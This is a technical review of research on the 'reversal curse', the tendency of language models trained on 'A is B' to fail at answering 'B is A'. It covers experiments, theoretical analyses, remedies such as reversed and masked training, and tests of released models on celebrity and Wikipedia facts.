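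Reversal in context has limits too. Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a hundred comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". To be correct, the model had to give a higher probability to "glon are less dangerous than femp" than to the same sentence with "more". The model still did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, but the gap was smaller than with the celebrities. To test whether the nonsense words were the cause, the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented words, and in-context accuracy fell considerably. They suspect that the model has trouble using a long prompt full of unfamiliar words. If so, their main comparison, which used plausible names, tested in-context reversal under favorable conditions.

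The researchers then had a language model read the training sentences in context and write out what followed from them, including rephrasings and reversals. They added this text to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set raised accuracy on the celebrities to about the level of in-context learning, and it also helped a lot on the nonsense comparisons.

Training a model on facts that have already been reversed is useful if the goal is a model that knows more, but it's weak evidence that the model got better at reversing what it had stored. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on a hierarchy of invented categories. They added model-written inferences about one set of categories to the training data, then asked about a second set that the model had learned without such inferences. The model did not do measurably better on the second set than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

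### When multiple-choice questions succeed

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that changing the form of the question can remove the failure but can also create a new one. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities, then asked them open questions and multiple-choice questions with the four options in the prompt. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

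| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Name first | the name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | the description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | the name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

When facts were taught name first, models did better on the inverse task if they were given answer options. A model that could not say who directed "A Journey Through Time" could usually pick Daphne Barrington from a list. Options had the opposite effect on the forward task for facts taught description first. A model that could say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" did no better than chance when it had to pick the composer from four names.

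Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' habit of recalling facts by starting from a name, which works only for facts learned name first. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and 70% to 100% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject, depending on the model and question. One model had learned, description first, that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him. When the original chat models were asked about real celebrities, over 90% of the facts they recalled also began with the name.

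When the researchers raised the number of passes over the description-first facts from 3 to 20, multiple-choice accuracy stayed around chance. They also trained the model on multiple-choice questions about a second group of description-first celebrities. This improved its answers to new questions about the second group but not to questions about the first.

From the successes, Lin and colleagues conclude that models understand that the name and the description belong to the same person, and that their problem is recalling facts backward. They seem right about recall, but the multiple-choice scores alone don't show understanding. A model with four names in its prompt can guess and check, using only the forward direction, by recalling the description of each name and checking which one matches. Simple co-occurrence of name and description in training would not explain the results, since the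 two occurred together just as often in the facts taught description first.

Forward checking would also explain why these models passed a four-option test while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to zero on another. Lampinen and colleagues, who tested Gemini, did not include the options in the prompt. They only measured how probable each name was after the description, so Gemini had no names to start from.

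A model that thinks before answering can supply the names itself. Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a few examples of this, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In one successful case, the question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a mystery novelist and many other people from its training, and rejected each because the description it had learned for them didn't match the question.

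This worked some of the time. Accuracy on a single attempt remained low. It rose with more attempts but stayed well below the model's accuracy with the facts in its prompt. The model has to generate the right name and then recall that person's description correctly, and it often failed at the second step. Guess-and-check also gets harder as the list of candidates grows from 120 celebrities to everyone in a large model's training data.

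### Training from scratch and on larger collections

Fine-tuning on a few dozen short facts is very different from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows from a huge amount of text. Pretraining mixes each fact with a vast number of others, and a well-known fact appears in many documents, in different orders and next to related information. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning and synthetic data limit their first experiment. They point to work by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training examples influence a pretrained model's output and found that examples in the matching order had far more influence than reversed ones.

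In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch so that the facts would not come from fine-tuning. Their main dataset contained biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name, followed by a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For half of the people, the models also trained on inverse questions, which gave some of these details and asked for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then tested the models with the same questions about the other half.

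Accuracy on the inverse questions was near zero, even when they gave all six details and asked only for a first name. Writing five versions of each biography with different wording and sentence order had raised accuracy on ordinary forward questions above 96%, but it didn't help with the inverse questions. Larger models and datasets with millions of people didn't help either. Scores rose only when the biographies put some details before the name, and then the task was no longer an inverse one. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models cannot do this kind of search at all. That fits their data well for answers without thinking, though the later result with Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that it isn't strictly true of models that think.

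*Latent learning* tested whether models fail at reversal because they have had too little practice. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own inverse, such as "contains" and "subset of". They trained a model from scratch on 20,000 forward facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them. It scored close to zero on the remaining 200 reversals, even though it had seen every relation reversed hundreds of times. The model had learned to reverse facts in context, but it did not apply this ability to facts stored in its parameters.

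The same kind of model did very well on the 200 reversals when an idealised retrieval system, which always included a relevant document, put the forward fact into its prompt among some irrelevant ones. It did so only if its training data included documents that stated a fact in both directions. Without them, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12%, so the model had to learn from examples even how to reverse a fact in its prompt.

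In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) reproduced the basic result on four sets of invented facts, including the celebrities and these relations. Ordinary next-token training again gave close to 0% on held-out reversals, although the models had seen many of the other facts in both directions. However, a preliminary experiment in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) suggests that such practice may help under some conditions. A small model memorised 100 facts about who was whose mother and then practised reversing 50 of them. The longer it had spent memorising, the better it did at reversing the other 50. The experiment covered only one relation, so it doesn't outweigh the much larger ones.

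Invented facts are also simpler and tidier than real ones. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) used 46 million real facts from the public database Wikidata. They further trained two T5 models and two LLaMA-2 models to predict the object of each fact from its subject and relation, written in a fixed format. They then tested the models on 1,050 facts from seven pairs of opposite relations, choosing facts whose inverses were not in the training data. As training went on, the models recalled more of the forward facts, but their answers to the inverse questions barely improved. They did get better, up to a point, at combining two stored facts to infer a third, so the training had not left them incapable of inference in general.

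This study is larger but less controlled. The models were trained on ordinary text before Wikidata, and nobody knows which of the 1,050 facts had already appeared there in reverse, so the change during training is more informative than the scores themselves. Some inverse questions may also have had several good answers, since one architect can design many museums, but the researchers checked only for the subject they had started from. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach with WikiReversal, a more realistic fine-tuning test that requires a lot of factual knowledge, and next-token training failed there too.

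Real facts also differ from those about the invented celebrities in being connected to other facts, which helps the models. Nothing else in the training data mentions Daphne Barrington, so a model can only get from her film to her name by reversing the one fact about her. But a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and has also read that eagles have wings can use the wings to judge that "eagles are a type of bird" is true, without reversing anything. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories with such connections, replacing the real words with nonsense. Fine-tuning alone then produced more correct reversals than chance would, but fewer than having the facts in the prompt.

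The *Latent learning* experiments included a similar hierarchy in two versions. The model did fairly well on reversals when related categories were strongly associated, but its accuracy dropped when the researchers chose wrong answers that shared the same associations. Chaudhry and colleagues separate strict reversals, where the model has no other way to reach the answer, from non-strict ones, where it can combine other facts. Thinking helped a great deal with non-strict reversals and much less with strict ones.

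The experiments on isolated facts all test strict reversals. They show that a model trained with next-token prediction on a fact in one direction doesn't normally learn it in the other, but not how often this matters in a released model, which may have read the fact in both orders or have some other way to arrive at it. Estimating that requires questions about real people, such as celebrities and their parents, and researchers then lose the control over training that makes invented facts so informative.

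## Why a fact learned one way is not learned the other way

GPT-3 could learn that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and still, when given the film, assign her name no higher probability than a random wrong name. Researchers have attributed this failure to the training objective, the order of facts in the training data, and the way models represent people and things. The objective is the easiest to examine because we can write it down.

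### What next-token training asks for

Write a fact as $A\,r\,B$, where $A$ is the name, $r$ the relation and $B$ the description, and treat each as a single token. Next-token training on this sentence maximises

$$\log P(A) + \log P(r \mid A) + \log P(B \mid A, r).$$

The inverse question supplies $B$ and the inverse relation $r^{-1}$, so a correct answer needs a high $P(A \mid B, r^{-1})$. The sum doesn't include this term, because the model predicts $A$ only once, at the start of the sentence, before $B$ appears. The model can therefore fit the sentence perfectly and still get the inverse question wrong.

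In principle, Bayes' rule lets us calculate the probability of $A$ given $B$ from the forward probabilities: $P(A \mid B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)/P(B)$. But when a model reads $B$, it computes the next-token probabilities directly instead of applying Bayes' rule to its other predictions, and nothing in training checks that these probabilities agree with the forward ones.

That leaves an indirect route. All of a model's predictions depend on the same parameters, so a training step that improves one prediction may improve another. Let $L_{\text{fwd}}$ be the loss on the forward fact and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the inverse question. A small step of size $\eta$ down the forward gradient changes the inverse loss by approximately

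$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{rev}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{fwd}}.$$

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, use this expression for one type of model, but it holds for any model that learns by gradient descent. Learning the fact forward also helps with the inverse if the gradients for the two point in similar directions, but has no effect on the inverse if they are perpendicular.

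### Two facts in a one-layer model

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues, analyzes a transformer with a single layer. To simplify the proof, the paper assumes that every entity is one token and shares no features with any other, that attention always weighs the entity and the relation equally, and that the vector for the inverse relation is the negative of the vector for the forward relation.

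Training then only has to find one matrix, with a column for each input token and a row for each possible answer. To answer a forward question, the model adds the entity's column to the relation's column and picks the answer whose row has the highest total. For an inverse question, it subtracts the relation's column instead.

Many matrices fit the training facts. Under these assumptions, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm that scores every right answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when the matrix has a simple, repetitive pattern.

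Suppose the model learns only that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Solving the problem for these two facts, and scaling the result to whole numbers, gives this matrix:

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For "Who is Alice's husband?", Bob gets 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else gets −3. For "Who is Bob's wife?", we subtract the "husband" column from Bob's column. Alice and Carol each get 2 and the two men get −2, so the scores show that the answer is one of the wives, but not which one.

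The missing knowledge would have to be in the upper-right block, where the rows for Alice and Carol meet the columns for Bob and Dan. That block contains only zeros, because the training examples can be fitted without it and any other pattern there would raise the nuclear norm. The right answer's margin over the other candidates is therefore exactly zero. Ma and colleagues prove that this tie occurs for any number of facts, provided the optimal matrix is unique. GPT-3 was similarly about as likely to produce the name Daphne Barrington as a random name.

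They then add "identity bridge" examples, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", for all four people. These contain no information about who is married to whom. The vector for "name" is zero, so each person's column now has to select that person without help. Solving the problem again, and rounding after scaling, gives:

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
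| Alice | 7 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| Carol | 0 | 7 | −4 | −1 | −7 |
| Bob | 0 | −7 | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| Dan | −7 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 7 |

The model still answers that Alice's husband is Bob, who scores 7 against 0 for the runner-up. But when asked who Bob's wife is, it now scores Alice 6 and Carol 3, so it gets the inverse right without having seen it.

The reason lies in the difference between the matching and non-matching entries in each block of the matrix. The identity examples force this difference to be 7 in the upper left and lower right, and the marriages force it to be 7 in the lower left. The two-by-two matrix of these differences has a nuclear norm of about 15.7 if the upper right is 0 and only 14 if it is 7, so minimizing the norm favors a positive value there. That value ends up at 3 because a larger one would make Alice compete with Bob as the answer when the question is Bob's own name.

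This result depends partly on the assumption about opposite relation vectors, which gives the model the relation between "wife" and "husband" in advance. A real model would have to learn that relation from other text.

The same idea was much less reliable in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reached 50% on inverse questions. Sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked when combined with six copies of each forward fact. Besides stating an identity, this sentence gives the model practice at producing Alice's name after the word "wife".

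Models trained with this recipe also learned, as a shortcut, to copy whichever name followed "wife" and say that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for two tokens and 10% for three. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. So next-token training can produce some reversals without any sentence in the inverse order, but this recipe is far from dependable.

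### Supplying the missing prediction

A more direct approach is to give the model text in which $B$ comes before $A$. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this by training on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. A sentence about Tom Cruise's birth that ended with his mother's name, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, also appeared as a string that began with her name and ended "born was Cruise". The model was still trained to predict the next token, but this now included predicting the son from the mother.

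The first test of training on reversed text used artificial facts about entities named with code words. The training data included half of the inverse facts, and the test asked for the other half. Standard training scored 0%. Reversing the order of all the words scored 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five, probably because the names came out backward too. Keeping each name in its normal order raised the score to 100% at every name length.

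On Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, the same method raised recall of a full name from 0% to 99% when the question gave all six details, but left it at 0% when the question gave only the birth date. The gains were much smaller for real people. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained this way, named a celebrity 3.6% of the time when given a parent's name, up from 0.9%.

A model trained only on reversed text has the same problem in the opposite direction. It learns $P(A \mid r, B)$ from the sentence $A\,r\,B$, so it never has to predict $B$ from $A$. *LEDOM* claims that its right-to-left models resolve the reversal curse, but supports this with a single example, in which the model was given "is the author of Harry Potter" and supplied "J.K. Rowling" in front. Right-to-left models are trained to predict the start of a sentence from its end, so the example does not test the opposite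 direction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 39.1%, against 57.3% for a left-to-right model with the same architecture and training data.

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the next-token objective has no preferred direction, since one can reverse a whole corpus and train on it in the same way. If so, the objective explains one-way learning only in combination with training text that gives a fact in one order.

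Another remedy changes which tokens the model has to predict and leaves the text as it is. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on facts about the invented celebrities, always with the name first. With next-token prediction, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 69% forward and 0% on the inverse. With blank-filling, it scored 72% and 88%. With the same switch, the 10-billion-parameter version went from 0% to 74% on the inverse. This is strong evidence for the explanation based on the training objective, because the model and the facts were the same in each comparison.

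Coda-Forno and colleagues narrowed down which blanks matter. They trained BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, to restore hidden tokens. They also trained Gemma-3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model, on each fact preceded by a copy of itself with blanks in it. The model might see "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then have to write out the full sentence, starting with the name. These are the scores on reversals that the models had not seen:

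| Facts | Next-token training | BERT, hidden tokens | Gemma, copy with blanks | Either method, name of the source never hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |

The last column comes from an ablation in which the blanks never covered $A$, the answer to the inverse question. The models could still see text on both sides, or a copy of it, but none of the earlier successes remained. A model therefore has to be trained to produce $A$, not just to see it together with $B$.

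Another test found the same thing in the forward direction. A masked model scored 0% on completing the original sentence with $B$ when $B$ was visible in every example but the model never had to restore it.

### Why filling a blank on one side helps on the other

Masked training on "___ is B" teaches a model to produce $A$ before $B$, which seems to supply the term that next-token training lacks. However, the inverse question has the form "B is ___", where the model must produce $A$ after $B$. Jeon and colleagues point out that the objective alone does not explain why learning the first form should help with the second.

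They study masked diffusion models, which learn by restoring randomly hidden tokens and can generate text in any order. In a one-layer version, when token $B$ is at position $j$, it adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of answer $A$ for a blank at position $i$. $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly $B$ suggests $A$, wherever $B$ is. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ determines how much of that evidence reaches the blank, and it does depend on position. If $p_i(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to $A$, then training on "___ is B" satisfies

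$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} \le -\alpha_{i,j}\,(1 - p_i(A)) < 0,$$

so each gradient step on $Y$ raises $Y_{A,B}$. The inverse question reads the same number, provided that the blank still attends to $B$ from the other side. The two gradients overlap because the two questions share a parameter.

Jeon and colleagues trained a one-layer diffusion model and a one-layer next-token model on pairs in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. They then tested the models on the reverse order, with the capital first and the lowercase letter hidden. The diffusion model restored the hidden letter 34% to 56% of the time, depending on the length of the sequence, while the next-token model scored 0%.

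In a further experiment, only the way the model represents positions changed. For sequences of ten tokens, accuracy was 11.5% when position was mixed into the content of each token, 43.1% with the rotary method that most current models use, and 99.8% with a method that only adjusts attention by distance. The facts and the objective stayed the same, so the objective cannot fully explain these differences.

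The letter pairs have no relation between them, however, so a model that merely associates "d" with "D" would pass. Association is not enough for real inverses. If femp are more dangerous than glon, a model should complete "glon are less dangerous than ___" with "femp", but it should not give that answer for "glon are more dangerous than ___". Coda-Forno and colleagues tried the false version on their masked models, which answered "femp" 0% of the time, showing that they had learned more than an association.

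Larger diffusion models still do much worse when a fact is reversed. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B". The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.7% and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9%. But it also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the parent and so keeps the direction of the training sentence. Changing the wording alone therefore lowered accuracy about as much as the worse of the two reversals.

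Their data on companies and chief executives better separate the effect of a question's direction from the effect of its wording. Scores were 83.7% and 77.8% for two wordings of the forward question, but 0.35% and 0.29% for two inverse questions.

He and colleagues attribute the gap to three causes: facts appear in only one order, the model restores names piece by piece, and too few examples connect a relation to its inverse. Their remedy addresses all three, but it raised the 46.7% only to 49.8% and the scores near 0.3% only to just under 3%. These small gains do little to confirm the diagnosis. Another possible cause is their question-answering stage, which hid only the answer and never the question, so the model was trained for 50 passes over the data to produce $B$ from $A$ but never $A$ from $B$.

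### Names and the things they refer to

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that an ordinary transformer can learn to reverse facts if each entity is represented by its own learnable vector instead of by its name. They trained models from scratch to predict the second entity in each fact. The models saw facts about one group of entities in both directions, but saw each fact about another group in only one direction. On the missing directions, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 is the score if it always ranked second.

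The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, with each token shared by ten entities, like first names and surnames. Accuracy fell to 0.0% in every ordinary transformer they tried. The models still predicted the second half of each fact from the first, and the test facts still appeared in one direction only, so neither the objective nor the order of the data can explain the drop.

Wang and Sun suggest that the failure is a case of the binding problem, the question of how a brain or network joins scattered information about one thing into a single concept. One of the two causes they propose is inconsistency. A transformer uses its lower layers to recognise a person it reads about and its upper layers to predict a person's name, and what it learns about someone in one set of layers may not carry over to the other.

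The other is entanglement. Suppose entities $a$ and $b$ activate the neurons of a layer in patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One training step that involves both then changes the representation of $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

If the patterns overlap, as they may for two people with the same surname, the last term is not zero, and what the model learns about $b$ also changes $a$.

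A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is meant to make the representations consistent. The model predicts the internal representation it would form on reading a name, instead of the name's tokens. It learned reversals this way, but less well with more layers. When 20 entities shared each token, the performance of some deeper models fell to near zero.

Adding a memory layer, which gives each name something close to its own entry, greatly improved the results. Widening the ordinary layers to about the same number of parameters helped only slightly. A memory layer without JEPA failed, which is expected if inconsistency is a separate problem. On arithmetic problems with up to 6,500 facts, the full design outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts.

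These experiments show that fixing both problems is enough in an artificial setting, but they do not show that these problems caused the failure in GPT-3. Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network each entity would be represented, and the memory layer assumes that every name belongs to a different entity. They acknowledge that this assumption would hinder learning if one thing had two names.

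Giving each entity a single token isn't always enough, either. The 1,000-entity experiment from *Latent learning*, which Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated, also used single tokens and reversed nearly all the other facts, but next-token training still scored near zero. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best score during training, which may explain part of the difference.

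In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) got next-token models to reverse facts without changing how the models handle names. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained models with 206 million parameters on facts such as who is whose husband, son or sister. For half of the families, they left out the facts about who is whose father or mother, which the models could work out from the facts about sons and daughters.

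All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With little or no weight decay, they did badly on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some runs reached nearly 100%, while others with the same settings but a different random seed still failed. Everyone in a family shared a family name, which left only a few candidates for each father. This makes the test easier than finding Daphne Barrington among unrelated people.

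These models and those without names did not fail, so next-token prediction does not always prevent reversal. The order of facts in the text is not decisive either, since GLM's score rose from 0% to 88% on the same sentences. But the representation account can't explain the results alone, because BERT scored 86.4% on the invented celebrities when $A$ was hidden and 0% when it was visible.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if we read them as describing different ways to lower the loss on the inverse question. Reversed text and blank-filling put the inverse prediction, or something close to it, into the training objective. Shared representations, weight decay and certain ways of encoding position make the forward gradient overlap more with the inverse gradient. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about isolated celebrities probably did neither.

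### One stored fact or two

A model that answers both questions may store the fact once and use it in both directions, or store it as two separate entries. The second matrix for Alice and Bob has separate entries, with the forward answer coming from the lower-left block and the inverse answer from the upper-right block. If we swapped the two lower numbers in Alice's column, the model would name Dan as her husband but would still name Alice as Bob's wife. The diffusion theory also has separate entries, $Y_{B,A}$ for going from $A$ to $B$ and $Y_{A,B}$ for going back, and masked training fills in both.

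Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a single representation in the masked models that had passed the reversal test. They recorded the activity of each layer's neurons just before the model answered, once for the forward question and once for the inverse. They measured the cosine distance between the two records, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

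Averaged over 20 facts, the distance between the two questions' representations was large. We might expect a small distance if both questions used the same representation. In BERT, a fact was about as far from its own reversal as from an unrelated fact. The researchers also measured the distance between BERT's representations of the same fact with and without the blank, to estimate the smallest distance they could expect.

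Two records can be far apart and still differ in a consistent way. In some models of word meaning, for example, the difference between "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen". The records of a fact and its reversal might likewise differ in a consistent way. To check, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the record of each reversal from that of its fact, and did the same for pairs of facts that were not reversals of each other. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier with one flat boundary, to tell the two kinds of difference apart, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

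For Gemma, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For BERT, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The records come from the moment before the model answers, when one has to lead to "A Journey Through Time" and the other to "Daphne Barrington", so they could differ greatly even if both drew on the same stored fact earlier on. The sample of 20 facts is also small. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe can miss a more complicated mapping, and they add that a masked model which reverses new facts correctly is arguably generalising in its behaviour, however it stores them.

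The successful models that Kim and colleagues trained show what a shared representation might look like. The researchers fitted a matrix $M_r$ for each relation, so that $s^{\top} M_r\, o$ would be close to 1 when the relation held between people $s$ and $o$ and close to 0 otherwise. In the middle layers of a model that could reverse facts, this identified the right person over 95% of the time, against a third for guessing. Since

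$$s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s,$$

the same matrix, transposed, should describe the inverse relation. It did: the transposed "husband" matrix picked out wives with high accuracy. In a model that could not reverse facts, neither test worked.

Editing the models gave more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues changed one fact at a time, giving a woman a different husband, by briefly training a single layer on the new sentence. Models that had passed the reversal test and models that had failed it both learned the sentence. Those that had passed usually also linked the new husband to the right wife and children, while those that had failed almost never did, and the edit disrupted more of their unrelated facts. So a next-token model can link the two directions closely enough that changing one changes the other, at least for tidy family data. Kim and colleagues did not check whether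 large pretrained models do the same.

A correct answer to an inverse question doesn't show that a model has a single concept of the fact. The model may have learned each direction separately, from text that gave both or through masked training. A wrong answer doesn't show that the connection is missing either, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that released models often recognise in multiple-choice questions what they fail to recall in reverse. Editing a fact in one direction and then asking for it in the other is more informative, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

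## Asking released models for known facts in both directions

Companies rarely publish the parameters or training data of their strongest models, but anyone can ask these models questions, so researchers have asked them for real facts in both directions. This shows how well a model can reverse facts after training on much of the internet, but not in which direction the training data stated them.

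### Celebrities and their parents

In the best-known example, from 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. Berglund and colleagues tested this failure on a larger scale by asking GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of a celebrity and a parent. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, making ten attempts per question because a parent may have several children. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs. A chart in the same paper gives a figure of 28%, which is probably the average over single attempts.

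The 79% and the 33% cover different sets of pairs. GPT-4 was asked the reverse question only for pairs it had answered correctly in the forward direction, so its forward accuracy on those pairs is 100% by construction and the gap is 67 points, not 46. This selection also leaves out any pair GPT-4 knew only from the parent's side. The 33% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often GPT-4 could reverse a fact it had just stated, but subtracting it from 79% or 100% gives a poor estimate of the gap between the two directions.

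A bigger problem is that people write far more about celebrities than about their parents, so the inverse question starts from a name that the model has rarely seen. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the model fails because the training text seldom puts the parent first, but a model that does badly with obscure names would produce the same result. Some parents also have common names, so a request to name a child of such a person has many correct answers, but the test accepts only one.

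GPT-4 may also have refused some questions. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals, and they made refusing easy by prompting it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know and including an example of that answer. They therefore repeated the test with Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. However, the Llama models were trained on text about the same famous children and obscure parents, so this check doesn't address the problem of fame.

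Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each order of a fact appeared in GPT-4's training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *Anchor Function* that the question about Tom Cruise's mother may just be more common than the one about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and that this is hard to check. Berglund and colleagues call their own conclusions from the test somewhat tentative. The original question is also no longer much use. Newer models probably answer it correctly, according to Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course. The page hints that this is because their training data postdate the study that made the question famous.

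### Two thousand facts from Wikipedia

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues built a larger and more careful test, WikiProfile, for *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject to an object that appears later in the text. The forward task is a direct question that asks for the object, and the inverse task is a reverse question that asks for the subject.

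One article is about the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question is which bassist formed Love and Money with the three former members of Friends Again, and the reverse question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two wordings of each question and used web search to discard facts whose questions had more than one answer.

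The researchers wanted to distinguish a fact that a model never stored from one that it stored but can't recall. They had each model answer every question eight times. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, its grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

To test whether a model has *encoded* a fact, they give it the article's text up to the object and have it either continue the text or answer a question about the object. The fact counts as encoded if the model, responding without thinking, gets a grade above 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. A model *knows* a fact only if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions, two direct and two reverse, which it answers without seeing the article.

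These are the results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of facts:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The smallest model had never stored most of the facts, while the largest had stored nearly all of them but often failed to produce them without the article. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 in every column.

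The direction of a question explains part of the difference between the facts a model has encoded and the facts it knows. When GPT-5 answered without thinking, it got both direct questions right for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions right for 74%. The other models also did worse on reverse questions, except Gemini-2.5-Flash. Changes in wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so the lower scores on reverse questions don't simply come from changing the question.

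Restricting this comparison to encoded facts could have biased it, because the encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places, and found that reverse questions were still harder.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how often GPT-5 succeeded in both directions. It knew about 65% of its encoded facts, and the rest follows by subtraction:

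| Outcome for GPT-5 without thinking | Share of encoded facts |
|---|---:|
| Direct and reverse both right | 65% |
| Only direct right | 18% |
| Only reverse right | 9% |
| Neither right | 8% |

GPT-5 correctly answered the reverse questions for about 78% of the facts it recalled directly and just over half of the facts it failed to recall directly. If the reverse answer always depended on the direct one, the second share would be close to zero.

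Some of these successes may come from how the questions are written. One reverse question asks for the Hindu temple complex in Delhi that opened on November 6, 2005. A model can guess Swaminarayan Akshardham from the description without using the date, but a model asked for the date has no similar clue. Other reverse questions need an extra clue to have only one answer. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about "There's Still Tomorrow" also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. Her name may be enough for a model to answer without using the festival. The nine-point gap therefore probably understates how hard it is to reverse a fact when the question contains no other clues.

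The gap may also be small because other documents state the same facts in the other order. WikiProfile defines direction by the order in one Wikipedia article, and the models were trained on much more than that article.

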